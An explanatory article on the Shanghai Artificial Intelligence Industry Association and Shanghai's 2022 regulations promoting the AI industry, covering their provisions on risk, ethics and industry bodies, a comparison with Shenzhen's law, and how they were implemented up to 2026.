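# The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association and Shanghai's 2022 Regulations on Promoting the AI Industry

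## Shanghai's AI policy and its industry body before the law, 2017 to 2022

The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) on 22 September 2022, and they took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *Shanghai rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022) described them as China's first provincial-level regulation on AI. Most of the Regulations' 72 articles concern computing power, data, money, talent and applications, and one chapter deals with risk and ethics.

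The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association (上海市人工智能行业协会, abbreviated SAIA) is the city's membership body for AI companies and institutes. It dates from 2020 and works under the guidance of the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city department in charge of the AI industry. The Commission had been organising AI companies into a joint body since 2019. Several articles of the 2022 Regulations give tasks to industry associations such as SAIA.

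### Four basic terms

Shanghai has the rank of a province. China's Legislation Law lets a provincial people's congress, or its standing committee, pass local regulations to suit local conditions, provided they do not contradict the constitution, national laws or the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Only national legislation can set crimes and their punishments, among other matters. The Chinese text of the Regulations, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), cites national laws and administrative regulations as its basis (Article 1) and applies only to activity inside the city (Article 3). Shanghai can therefore spend money on AI, set up committees and direct its own departments, but it cannot release a local company from a duty under national law.

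An industry association is a non-profit legal person that companies and other organisations in one line of business form voluntarily. The current city rules are the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Industry Associations and Chambers of Commerce* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026; rules from 2002 applied when the AI association formed. Under the current rules, the civil affairs department registers associations, inspects them every year and rates them, while the department responsible for the industry gives professional guidance. Associations must finance themselves and be separate from government, but they work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's model charter, *上海市行业协会商会章程示范文本* (2026), includes a clause that allows managers who are Party members to hold posts in the association's Party organisation,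 and leaders of that organisation to hold management posts. An association can write codes of conduct for its members. The measures listed in the city rules for members who break them are alerts and circulars of criticism, and any member is free to leave. Since February 2026, state bodies in Shanghai have had to consult the relevant associations when drafting local regulations, technical standards or development plans that affect an industry.

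A group standard is a technical standard issued by an association rather than the state. The Shanghai AI Industry Association's trial rules, *上海市人工智能行业协会团体标准管理办法*, define it as a standard that the association develops within the scope of its charter and publishes for members or the public to adopt. Adoption is voluntary. A group standard may fill a gap in national, industry and local standards, or it may be stricter than they are. The association's group standards carry the code T/SAIAS.

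The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly conference and exhibition in Shanghai, first held in September 2018. Huang and Qiao counted more than 1,200 leading experts and over a hundred new products at the 2025 edition (*从上海到世界*, 2025). The city also uses the conference to announce policy, and released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance there in 2024 (China Daily, *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all*, 2024).

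### From the 2017 policy to the 2019 alliance

On 14 November 2017 the city government published its implementing opinions on "new-generation" AI, a few months after the State Council issued a national plan under the same label. The opinions contained 21 measures, according to China Daily's *Shanghai positions itself as nation's AI hub* (2017). The government wanted an AI industry worth more than 100 billion yuan by 2020, ten benchmark companies, six demonstration areas and more than a hundred demonstration applications. It also expected AI to help upgrade "social governance", as Xu reported in *Shanghai Rolls Out New Policy to Boost Next-Generation AI Market* (2017).

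A second package came out at the first WAIC. Ren (2018), in *Shanghai Brings In New Measures to Boost AI Development*, reported 22 measures with a focus on talent, data and capital. These were probably the city's implementing measures on the "high-quality development" of AI (关于加快推进人工智能高质量发展的实施办法). Shanghai SASAC, the commission that supervises the city's state-owned companies, wrote in its report on the launch of the AI development alliance, *上海仪电发起成立上海人工智能发展联盟*, that the government had called for the alliance in those implementing measures. In a second report, *上海人工智能发展联盟揭牌成立* (2019), Shanghai SASAC also credited the government with the idea but traced it to the "implementing opinions", the name of the 2017 policy.

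This was not unusual. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes such alliances as a way for the Chinese state to coordinate local governments, companies and universities in line with its priorities. It cites a count of 190 AI alliances in China in 2019, twice as many as in 2017.

The Shanghai AI Development Alliance (上海人工智能发展联盟) was launched on 25 April 2019 at a ceremony in Yangpu district. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai focuses on building an AI innovation ecosystem and a new platform* (2019), 22 organisations founded it under the commission's guidance. The state-owned electronics and information technology group INESA led them. The founders included Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek, SenseTime and Yitu, along with the carmaker SAIC, a bank,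 a securities broker, an insurer, two developers of industrial zones and the local arms of the three national telecom carriers. Microsoft's research centre in Shanghai and the Swiss-Swedish engineering group ABB also joined. In the news item *AI alliance formed as city readies for future* (2019), the Shanghai Municipal People's Government said this mix of industries distinguished the alliance from other tech alliances. Many of the founders were more likely to buy AI than to make it, which suited the city's policy of letting applications drive the industry.

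At the first meeting of the alliance's chairmen, on 24 May 2019, the head of the commission, Wu Jincheng, asked the alliance to coordinate resources, represent the industry and strengthen industry norms. The commission's chief engineer, Zhang Ying, asked it for research on policy, standards, norms and ethics, and for suggestions for the city's AI rules, as the commission reported in *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance held the first chairmen meeting* (2019).

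The alliance held its first council meeting on 2 July 2019. By then 55 organisations sat on the council and more than a hundred had joined as members. Wu Jianxiong, who chaired both INESA and the alliance, set it five tasks, which Shanghai SASAC recorded at some length:

1. Act as a bridge between government, companies and universities, with the government guiding and companies at the centre.
2. Bring order to the industry: build a system of AI standards, study legal, ethical and social questions, and promote global governance of AI, mainly through specialised committees.
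3. Share resources among members, with the stronger helping the weaker.
4. Build up the industry around its leading companies, partly by helping to run an international AI innovation contest.
5. Work with counterparts in the neighbouring provinces of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui.

The alliance followed up on standards to some extent. At a gala during WAIC on 30 August 2019, it announced committees for finance, medicine and education, which were to work on industry standards, technical exchange, shared data and applications. Shanghai SASAC's account of the evening, *AI Gala点亮黄浦江畔，全球人工智能精英汇聚上海滩！* (2019), mentions no separate committee for law or ethics. Most of the rest of the account covers prizes and five branded series of events.

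On 2 July 2019, the day of the alliance's first council meeting, the city set up a separate group to deal with risk, the AI industry security expert advisory committee. *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019), by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, names He Jifeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as director and Jiang Changjun, president of Donghua University, as his deputy. The members came from universities, research institutes and companies, and a cybersecurity research institute provided the secretariat. Officials from the central cyberspace authorities and the vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society attended the opening.

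At that meeting the committee issued the Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai. The initiative has eight objectives: facing the future, putting people first, clear responsibilities, privacy protection, fair algorithms, transparent supervision, peaceful use and open cooperation. It was a declaration, and the commission's report mentions no procedure for enforcing it against companies. The committee also opened a worldwide call for papers and practical cases on AI security, with results due at WAIC that summer.

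### How the association came about

The association made its public debut on 11 July 2020, at the close of that year's WAIC. He (2020), in *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, listed it among the industry platforms launched that day, and Ma and Yi (2020), in *智联世界 共同家园*, reported the unveiling of its nameplate. According to a profile on the *Sponsors* page of the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), ten companies including INESA "jointly initiated and established" the association at the beginning of 2020, under the commission's guidance, and it was formally founded at the WAIC ceremony.

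This does not establish when the association gained legal personality. An association in Shanghai does so by registering with the civil affairs department, not by holding a nameplate ceremony. "The beginning of 2020" could be when it registered or only when the ten companies made their decision.

It is unclear whether the association grew out of the alliance, though considerable evidence suggests it did. INESA led the alliance and helped to found the association. The same commission guided both, and both use the abbreviation SAIA. The alliance's themes were "empowerment, innovation, cooperation", and a profile on Fudan University's *Partners* page gives the same three words as the association's concept of development. The two bodies also had similar kinds of members. The Fudan profile lists Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime alongside Bank of China, Shanghai Electric and a hospital group. However,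 neither profile mentions the alliance, and the association had ten founders while the alliance had 22. The association most likely took over the alliance's role, but a formal succession remains unproven.

The association's profile for the 2021 conference also describes it as "the only social organization that represents the Shanghai artificial intelligence industry". This seems inconsistent with the existence of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association, a separate body whose group standards carry the code T/SAITA. According to Minhang District Government's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association* (2023), 13 organisations founded it in July 2019, it answers to the city's science and technology commission, and it had 317 members at the end of 2022. It has a standards committee too. One of its founders, First Pacific Technology Group, had helped start the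 2019 alliance three months earlier. The two associations thus recruit from the same industry under different city departments, and their abbreviations, SAIA and SAITA, are easy to confuse.

### The call for a local law

Shanghai had 1,149 key AI companies by the end of 2020, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's five-year plan for the industry, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021), issued on 27 December 2021. The Shanghai Municipal Information Office put the industry's 2020 output at 224.6 billion yuan, more than double the 2017 target. The commission's new target was 400 billion yuan by 2025, with growth of at least 12% a year. Growth of 12% a year from the 2020 figure would bring output to about 396 billion yuan, just short of the target.

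The commission listed insufficient governance among four weaknesses of the years up to 2020, because the laws, standards and supervision that AI needed were still incomplete. The other weaknesses were a shortage of original research results, shallow use of AI in traditional industries and a lack of top talent. The city had already begun to explore local legislation, and the plan aimed to advance this work. The commission also wanted pilots and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, as well as ethical standards for particular branches of AI and a system of security risk levels.

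The plan left much of the remaining work to the industry. It provided for self-discipline, a code of conduct for people who work in AI, ethics training and review procedures inside companies. The commission encouraged industry organisations to write group standards and planned to rely on associations and alliances to spread standards and keep competition orderly. It listed the association among the bodies founded by 2020 but did not name it as responsible for any of these tasks.

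Two months later, on 26 February 2022, a vice mayor, Zhang Wei, also called for work on a local AI law at a meeting of the city's AI strategy advisory committee, according to the commission's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022). Wu Jincheng, still head of the commission, put the governance system first among his three priorities for the next stage. The experts present included Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of SenseTime, and Zhu Long, a co-founder of Yitu, so companies that the law would cover could speak directly to the officials preparing it, without going through the association. He Jifeng and Jiang Changjun, the two heads of the 2019 security committee, were also members of the advisory committee.

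The strategy committee already existed in July 2019, when the city built the security committee on it. Article 7 of the Regulations, adopted seven months after the February meeting, requires the city to have a committee of this kind. The article thus gave a legal basis to the strategy committee, which had existed for at least three years.

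## What the 2022 regulations say on risk, ethics and industry associations

The city's legislature had released a draft of the Regulations for public comment by 2 September 2022, about three weeks before it adopted the final text (MLex, *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry*, 2022). The six chapters cover general provisions (Articles 1 to 12), basic resources and research (13 to 26), industrial development (27 to 45), applications (46 to 63), governance and security (64 to 70) and supplementary provisions (71 and 72). The aim stated in Article 1 is high-quality development of the industry and a "world-class" AI cluster. On the day of adoption, Yan Rui, director of legal affairs in the legislature's standing committee, told the press that the law was meant to promote the industry and that it emphasised innovation and guidance for future development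 (Wang, *Shanghai regulation to help boost AI*, 2022).

Governance takes up only seven articles. Articles 9 and 16, in earlier chapters, also bear on risk.

### What is allowed and what is encouraged

Article 9 encourages innovative activities in AI except where national or city rules explicitly prohibit them. The economy and informatization commission is also to work with other departments to "explore" a negative list for AI research and applications, which names what is restricted and leaves everything else open. The article sets no deadline for the list and no criteria for what should go on it.

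Article 16, on the trade in algorithm models, encourages companies or third parties to test and evaluate them. Where a model involves the public interest, it encourages those responsible to send an evaluation report to the commission and other competent departments, and to explain the model's basic principle and purpose in terms the public can understand. Neither step is compulsory, and the Regulations do not define "public interest". The commission is also to explore a filing system for models that have been tested and evaluated. Since testing is voluntary, a company could apparently stay out of such a system by not having its model tested.

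### How the Regulations sort AI by risk

Article 64 places AI under China's "overall" approach to national security and requires the relevant departments to inspect and supervise AI applications in accordance with the law. Article 65 contains the actual method, which depends on the level of risk:

- **High risk:** products and services come under list management and undergo a compliance review, on the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability.
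- **Low and medium risk:** pre-disclosure and post-control apply. The provider discloses in advance and the authorities step in afterwards if needed. The stated purpose is to make trial use easier.

The city government is to issue the detailed procedures separately. These will be important because the Regulations neither define "high-risk" nor give examples. In the Chinese text, the sentence on high-risk products has no grammatical subject, so it does not specify who keeps the list or who carries out the review. A department could do both, or providers could review their own products and report the result. Article 65 also does not specify what a provider of a lower-risk product must disclose, or to whom.

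The same article requires the government to revise or abolish rules as the technology changes, and to explore tiered governance and regulatory sandboxes. It also allows departments to list minor offences in the development of AI that will not lead to administrative penalties. Officials would respond to these with criticism, guidance and face-to-face meetings. Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang interviewed, defended this tolerance by arguing that research involves constantly making mistakes. His argument is reasonable for a laboratory, but the article covers illegal acts in the development of the industry generally, including those of companies with products already on sale.

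Shanghai already had such lists. The city's urban management enforcement bureau issued one with the justice bureau in 2019 and another in 2023. In a note on later draft rules, it counted 10,735 cases since 2023 in which offenders avoided penalties, worth 8.631 million yuan in total, or about 800 yuan a case. The bureau also acknowledged that some officers using the lists did not dare to waive penalties, while others waived them arbitrarily.

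### The ethics committee

Article 66 requires the city to set up an expert committee on AI ethics with six duties:

1. Organise the drafting of ethical guidelines for AI.
2. Guide universities, research institutes, companies and industry organisations in research on AI ethics, and promote participation in Chinese and international discussions and rule-making.
3. Encourage AI companies to explore their own systems for ethical safety.
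4. Assess the potential risks of AI applications in key areas such as life and health and public safety.
5. Provide advice on AI ethics, including to government departments making decisions.
6. Carry out education and publicity on ethical safety.

The fourth duty comes closest to oversight, but Article 66 does not require companies to cooperate with an assessment, and the committee cannot order a company to change or withdraw a product. The article also does not specify how many members the committee should have, who appoints them or whether it must publish its findings.

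### Prohibited conduct and special cases

Article 67 applies to anyone who researches, develops or uses AI in the city. It prohibits:

1. products and services that endanger national security or public safety;
2. products and services that endanger users' personal safety or property, or infringe their privacy or rights over personal information;
3. products and services that discriminate against users because of ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation or religious belief;
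4. the use of algorithms for price discrimination, consumer fraud, monopoly or unfair competition;
5. the use of deep synthesis, meaning AI that generates or alters media such as images and voices, for purposes the state prohibits;
6. other acts that violate laws, regulations, public order or good morals.

In the official English translation from the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, developers must "observe ethical standards", but the Chinese text only requires them to strengthen their ethical awareness (增强伦理意识). This is a much weaker duty, and a breach would be hard to prove.

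Article 68 covers biometric identification, such as face recognition. Companies that provide such services or supply the technology must adopt "secure and controllable" safeguards and set up systems for managing their algorithms. The city's cyberspace department and other departments must supervise them. The article contains no rules of its own on consent or data retention.

Article 69 covers employers that use AI to help with labour discipline, work assignments, recruitment or promotion. They must comply with laws, regulations and ethical norms, must not set discriminatory conditions and must protect employees' lawful rights. The Chinese wording makes compliance with ethical norms (伦理规范) a requirement, so employers have a stricter duty on paper than developers have under Article 67.

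Under Article 70, the city is to expand the use of AI in education, medical care and social care for the benefit of older people, disabled people, women, minors and other groups with special needs. Providers of "intelligent" public services must take these groups' needs into account and offer alternatives where necessary. For example, a hospital that moves its appointments to an AI system might have to keep a staffed desk. The duty does not extend to ordinary commercial services.

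### What the law gives to associations

The Regulations use "industry organisations" to mean the AI industry association and other AI-related bodies. The tasks below are therefore not reserved for SAIA, and the similarly named SAITA could also take them on.

Only Article 8 directly imposes duties on the associations, using the word "shall" (应当). Elsewhere the law either encourages the associations or instructs government bodies to involve them.

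| Article | Task for industry organisations | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Protect members' lawful interests, promote AI technology and cooperation within the industry, strengthen self-regulation, collect statistics, write standards | Duty of the associations |
| 16 | Draw up a recommended catalogue of algorithm models, to make trading them safer and more efficient | The commission and other departments guide the associations |
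| 16 | Write guidelines on cooperation in algorithm innovation and improve the sharing of benefits from trade in models | Encouraged |
| 37 | Help lead the drafting of national, industry and local standards | Government must support this |
| 37 | Develop group standards ahead of official ones | Departments must guide companies and associations |
| 42 | Write standards for grading the intelligence of robots and testing the safety of their applications | Departments must push associations to do so |
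| 49 | Write methods for evaluating how well AI applications perform | Departments must organise this |
| 50 | Write guidelines for valuing AI assets, such as computing power, models and data sets, in Pudong New Area | Pudong must promote this as part of a valuation system it is to explore |

The official English version uses "encourage" in Articles 42 and 50, where the Chinese text has the stronger 推动, to push or promote. Even with the stronger verb, the duty falls on the government, not the associations. If no robot standard appears, the government departments have neglected their task, but it is hard to see what SAIA has breached except its general duty under Article 8 to write standards.

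Article 37 allows a standard that leads in China and is advanced internationally to carry a special "Shanghai Standard" mark for AI, after a voluntary application and a third-party evaluation. Separately, the city's market regulation department must write official local standards and guide the standardization committee's work on them.

Article 49 also requires departments to create a mechanism for rating how intelligent AI products are, and to explore ways of assessing the products' wider effect on society. No other provision in the law connects the associations' work to social impact. The self-regulation in Article 8 could cover risk and ethics, but the article mentions neither. It also provides no funding and gives the associations no power over non-member companies.

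### An example: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a Shanghai company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and an employer in the city uses it to decide whom to interview. The software falls under the Regulations because Article 71 lists machine learning and natural language processing among the technologies covered. Article 9 allows the company to sell it unless another rule forbids the sale.

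Article 69 explicitly covers recruitment, so an employer that sets the software to reject women or people over 35 would fairly clearly be imposing a discriminatory condition. It is less clear how the article applies if nobody sets such a condition but the model has picked up a bias from past hiring decisions. The wording (不得设置歧视性条件) suggests a condition that somebody has set, though the employer must still protect employees' lawful rights and follow ethical norms.

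The vendor's duties are less clear. Article 67 forbids products that discriminate against "users", a term the Regulations do not define. The employer is the obvious user, but the bias harms the applicant. Applicants arguably become users if they upload their CVs to the vendor's website, but not if the employer uploads them. The ban on acts that violate other laws would still apply, so the vendor's liability would depend largely on those laws.

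Several other articles might apply:

- **Article 16:** if hiring counts as a matter of public interest, the law encourages the vendor to submit an evaluation report and explain the ranking in plain language. The vendor may decline.
- **Article 65:** if the software is high-risk, it goes on the list and needs a compliance review. If not, pre-disclosure is enough. The Regulations alone do not allow the vendor to work out which applies.
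- **Article 66:** the ethics committee could examine hiring software, but employment is not among the key areas that the article names.
- **Article 68:** the rules on biometrics apply if the software also checks applicants' identity by face or voice in video interviews.
- **Article 70:** alternatives for older or disabled applicants become compulsory only if the software forms part of a public service, such as a public job centre.

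No single department is in charge of hiring software. Under Article 6, the commission oversees the AI industry as a whole, the cyberspace department handles network security and online content, and the market regulation department handles standards and product quality. Article 6 gives the human resources department only the task of making policies to promote the industry, though it would seem the natural supervisor of hiring. Article 69 names no supervisor, and the Regulations contain no complaints procedure for applicants who suspect discrimination. SAIA could write a group standard on testing hiring software for bias, but the vendor would not have to follow it.

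### The objection that a promotion law binds no one

The Regulations have no chapter on penalties. They are what Chinese lawyers call promotion-type legislation (促进型立法), which relies more on support and encouragement than on prohibitions. In *央地互动视角下我国数字经济立法之优化*, Song Baozhen (2025) criticises local digital economy laws of this type for containing few duties and little liability, which lets officials leave a clause unimplemented without breaking the law, or implement it selectively as local finances allow. Song counted 37 uses of "encourage", 59 of "support" and 24 of "relevant departments" in Guangzhou's digital economy regulations, and found that the text did not make clear how to encourage or support anyone, or which departments were relevant.

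Shanghai's AI Regulations have much the same style. "Encourage" (鼓励) appears about 30 times in the Chinese text, but the governance chapter never uses it. The soft words in that chapter are "explore" and "may".

The main reply is that national laws supply the penalties. Jiao Haitao explains in *论“促进型”经济法的运行机制*, a general article on promotion laws, that a binding clause in such a law can support a court judgment, but usually only in combination with another law. For example, China's Cleaner Production Promotion Law requires packaging designers to consider the packaging's effects on health. A consumer harmed by packaging could cite that clause, but would also need to rely on civil law and the rules on personal injury and product quality.

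Jiao also argues that heavy liability would defeat the purpose of such laws, because companies follow them when they benefit and volunteer information that they would hide from an authority looking to punish. *Promotional Legislation as Implementation of the Constitution* (2024) defends promotion laws on related grounds, as a shift from supervision after the event to guidance beforehand. This reasoning suits pre-disclosure quite well, since the authorities need providers to be open about their products.

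Incentives can also reward the wrong behaviour. Jiao describes an official scheme that named "China Top Brand" products, under which many companies worked on winning over officials instead of improving quality. The recommended catalogue in Article 16 and the "Shanghai Standard" mark in Article 37 could have the same effect, particularly if associations draw up the catalogue for their own members.

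The reply works for most of Article 67. Its bans on fraud, monopoly and infringement of personal information concern conduct that national law already regulates, and two of its six items explicitly refer to other rules. The reply also largely works for discrimination by employers. But it does not help with the parts that Shanghai added itself, so the objection is strongest there. A national law on consumer rights or personal information cannot punish a provider for skipping a pre-disclosure that only Article 65 requires, or a department for never drawing up the high-risk list. For officials who neglect such tasks, Jiao expects political accountability, such as internal discipline or resignation, to matter more than legal liability.

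The regulations could have included penalties. Jiao notes that the Cleaner Production Promotion Law, also a promotion law, holds companies liable for breaking its mandatory rules. Shanghai had also gone further in its own data regulations, where Article 54, cited by Song, makes platforms answerable under public law, as well as in civil suits, for protecting personal information. Song still sees value in local laws as trials from which the national legislature can learn, though this requires a city to put its new rules into practice.

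### Shenzhen's regulations of August 2022

Shenzhen's legislature adopted AI regulations on 30 August 2022, about three weeks before Shanghai's, but they took effect on 1 November, a month after Shanghai's. An official interpretation included in CSET's translation, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), describes them as China's first special legislation for the AI industry. This doesn't contradict Shanghai's claim to the first provincial-level regulations, because Shenzhen is a city within Guangdong province.

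Shenzhen's law has a similar structure to Shanghai's and also leaves the detailed rules on risk levels to the city government. It requires advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications, and advance disclosure followed by tracking for the rest. It does not define "high-risk" either, but directs regulators to consider the risk level, the setting and the scope of influence.

Shenzhen is stricter with companies in several ways. Its ethics committee must assess and supervise how AI companies implement ethical norms, while Shanghai's only encourages and advises them. Providers must explain their algorithms in plain terms when these are used in public decision-making or in commercial fields involving the public interest, which is voluntary in Shanghai. Organisations engaged in AI research and applications must also assess the possible harm from their products. Shenzhen's regulations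 set no penalties of their own for prohibited conduct, but they state outright that violators face punishment or liability under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights, whereas readers of Shanghai's regulations have to infer this.

Associations have a smaller role in Shenzhen. They must carry out self-regulation and urge companies to compete lawfully, and the city encourages them to help write standards, but they have no specific tasks like those Shanghai gives them on robots, algorithm catalogues and asset valuation. Shenzhen's law does encourage people to report violations of AI rules and ethical norms to industry organisations as well as to the government, which gives associations a part in handling complaints that they lack in Shanghai.

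Neither law is better on every point for the job applicant in the example above. Shenzhen's law would require the vendor to assess how the software might affect personal rights and interests. But it has no article on hiring, and its ban on discrimination against users omits age and occupation, which Shanghai's includes.

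## What became of the risk and ethics provisions, 2022 to 2026

Under Articles 9, 65 and 66, the city was to issue procedures for high-risk and lower-risk AI, explore a negative list and set up an ethics committee. It could also draw up a list of minor offences that go unpunished. An ethics committee exists, but there is much less evidence of the other three measures, and since 2023 national rules have covered many of the same matters.

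### The risk procedures and the two lists

It is unclear whether the city government ever issued the procedures that Article 65 calls for. Neither its 2023 measures on large models nor its 2025 measures on AI applications contain them or use the category "high-risk". A July 2026 Kankan News television item on Shanghai's approach to AI governance, *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善*, still presented list management and pre-disclosure as the city's method, but gave no example of a listed product or a completed review.

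On 24 July 2026 the Communist Party's city committee adopted opinions on AI development and governance. Its resolution, published in Yicai's *十二届上海市委九次全会决议* (2026), called for better testing and stronger safety supervision. Zhao Caijing of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wrote in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地* (2026) that the opinions provide for tiered supervision of AI in key industries, along with technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. A month later the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, told officials to "establish and improve" (建立健全) tiered supervision, as reported in Yicai's *奋力把上海打造成为人工智能发展和治理创新高地！* (2026).

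"Establish and improve" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, so it does not prove that the city was starting from nothing. But Article 65 had directed the city to explore tiered governance four years earlier, and if that had led to a working system of lists and reviews, Zhao's article on safety governance would probably mention it. The article does not refer to the Regulations. Zhao names government services, medicine and finance as high-risk fields, and proposes assessing AI there before use and monitoring it afterwards. This is more specific than anything in Article 65, but it is one researcher's proposal.

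The 2023 and 2025 measures also contain neither a negative list nor a list of AI offences that go unpunished. Either could exist in a separate notice. The provisions for both lists are so loosely worded that failing to issue them would not break the law. The risk procedures are a firmer commitment, and without them the hiring software vendor in the earlier example still cannot tell which rules apply to it.

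### The ethics committee

The Shanghai Municipal AI Ethics and Governance Expert Committee existed by July 2024. The programme of a law forum at that year's WAIC, reproduced in NetEase's *议程|2024世界人工智能大会法治论坛*, lists Shi Weidong as the committee's deputy director. Shi, also a full-time vice-president of the Shanghai Law Society, presented guidelines on the governance of humanoid robots at the forum.

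This is probably the committee that Article 66 requires, although the Chinese text of the article calls it simply an AI ethics expert committee (人工智能伦理专家委员会) and the forum programme does not mention the Regulations. The AI industry security committee of 2019 is a separate body.

Web searches turn up no founding date, member list or other guidelines linked to the committee. The programme shows that the deputy director presented the robot guidelines, but not that the committee wrote them. Article 66 makes such guidelines one of the committee's tasks. It also requires risk assessments, but there is no published example of one. The committee may be advising departments privately, as Article 66 allows, but companies and the public can learn little from unpublished advice.

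### Testing and subsidies

The city did more about testing. On 20 October 2023 five city bodies, including the commission and the cyberspace office, issued 11 measures on large models, the AI systems behind chatbots and similar products. One stated purpose of the document, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), is to implement the Regulations.

Three of the measures bear on safety:

- **Testing:** the city would build a national-level centre to test large models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility. Companies were encouraged to use it but did not have to.
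- **Purchasing:** the city would support state-owned companies and public institutions in giving preference to models that had passed through testing and evaluation.
- **Compliance:** officials would keep in regular contact with providers of online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and help them complete the safety assessments and algorithm filings that national rules require.

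The purchasing preference is probably the most useful of the three. Article 16 of the Regulations encourages testing but offers nothing in return, whereas the preference gives a company that hopes to sell to a state-owned hospital or bank a commercial reason to get its model tested. However, the measures do not specify what score a model needs or whether a poor result on ethics would rule it out.

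Most of the other measures concern computing power, data, applications and talent. The same priorities shaped the city's next large AI plan, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案*, which was also meant to implement the Regulations. The city government's general office issued it on 20 December 2024. Its main targets for the end of 2025, none of which concerned safety, included more than 100 EFLOPS of computing power (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second), about 50 demonstration results from open industry data sets, and three to five incubators for large models.

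The commission's measures of 28 July 2025, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), do not cite the Regulations. They offer companies the following support:

| Purpose | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Renting computing power | 600 million yuan in vouchers; up to 30% of the rent from the city, or up to 100% for at most a year with help from the districts |
| Using another company's model | 300 million yuan in vouchers; up to half of a contract, at most 5 million yuan |
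| Buying training data | 100 million yuan in vouchers; up to 30% of a contract, at most 5 million yuan |
| Research on key technologies | Up to 30% of a project's investment, at most 50 million yuan |
| New research institutes under leading scientists | Up to 500 million yuan over three to five years |
| Service platforms, including those for safety governance and for testing | Up to half of a project's investment, at most 20 million yuan |

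The vouchers alone come to 1 billion yuan. Safety governance has no budget of its own and appears only in the last row, where it shares funding with platforms for shared technology, pilot production and other services. These offers show that the city mainly wanted companies to build and use more AI, but they don't show how much it paid out under any heading.

### Model filing

The Regulations date from two months before the release of ChatGPT. Within a year of their adoption, the national government had issued interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. For chatbots and similar services, these did much of what Shanghai had planned to explore for itself. In outline, model filing works as follows:

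1. The provider checks whether it needs to file. The duty covers generative AI services that are open to the public in China and can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
2. The provider carries out a safety assessment, which covers the training data and the model's answers to test questions.
3. The provider submits the assessment and other documents to the cyberspace office of its province, or in this case of Shanghai.
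4. The local office examines the application and passes it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which makes the final decision. Successful models receive a filing number.

National filing is compulsory for the services it covers, unlike the local system envisioned in Article 16 of the Regulations. It also leaves little room for Article 65's lighter treatment of lower-risk products, because the provider of a public chatbot must file even if it believes the chatbot is harmless.

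Shanghai has mostly responded by helping companies through the national procedure. Besides the assistance promised in 2023, the city now has a compliance centre for large models at Mosu Space, an AI hub in Xuhui district. Kankan News described it as the city's first such centre with a physical office, offering help with everything from data security to algorithm filing.

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission counted 60 large models that had completed filing by the end of 2024, and 137 in its report for 2025. The 77 models added in 2025 outnumber all those filed in earlier years. These totals do not show how many applications failed or what changes the authorities demanded, so they are better evidence of the industry's growth than of its safety.

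Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* (2026) reported 196 generative AI services by 30 June 2026. This figure may not belong to the same series as the earlier ones, because the article used the word for registration (登记) rather than filing (备案). The authorities usually reserve registration for applications built on a model that has already been filed.

### The national ethics measures of April 2026

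Model filing does not cover much of the AI that companies develop for internal use or sell to other businesses. The software that ranks job applicants would probably not need to be filed if only employers could use it. A second set of national rules, the trial measures on AI ethics review, covers more of this AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued the measures on 3 April 2026, and they took effect immediately. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

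The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work, and must set up ethics committees in line with the general science ethics rules of 2023. The project leader applies to the committee with a plan, a risk assessment and a written commitment to follow ethical rules. An organisation without a suitable committee must use an outside service centre.

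At least five committee members must attend a full review. They examine, among other things, whether the choice of training data and the system's design guard against bias and discrimination, and whether users can intervene in how the system runs. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must generally review approved projects again at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Two members are enough to review projects that pose no more risk than everyday life.

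Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. The national list covers the development of:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

For this second review, most Shanghai companies would apply to a department chosen by the city government. Centrally owned companies and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the national departments. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the company's committee then makes the final decision in light of their opinion.

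Article 26 of the measures lets a project skip the expert review if it is already subject to filing, registration or approval and that procedure includes ethical requirements. Many public chatbots could therefore skip the expert review, though they would still need the internal review. Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but none of the 37 articles in its translation includes this requirement.

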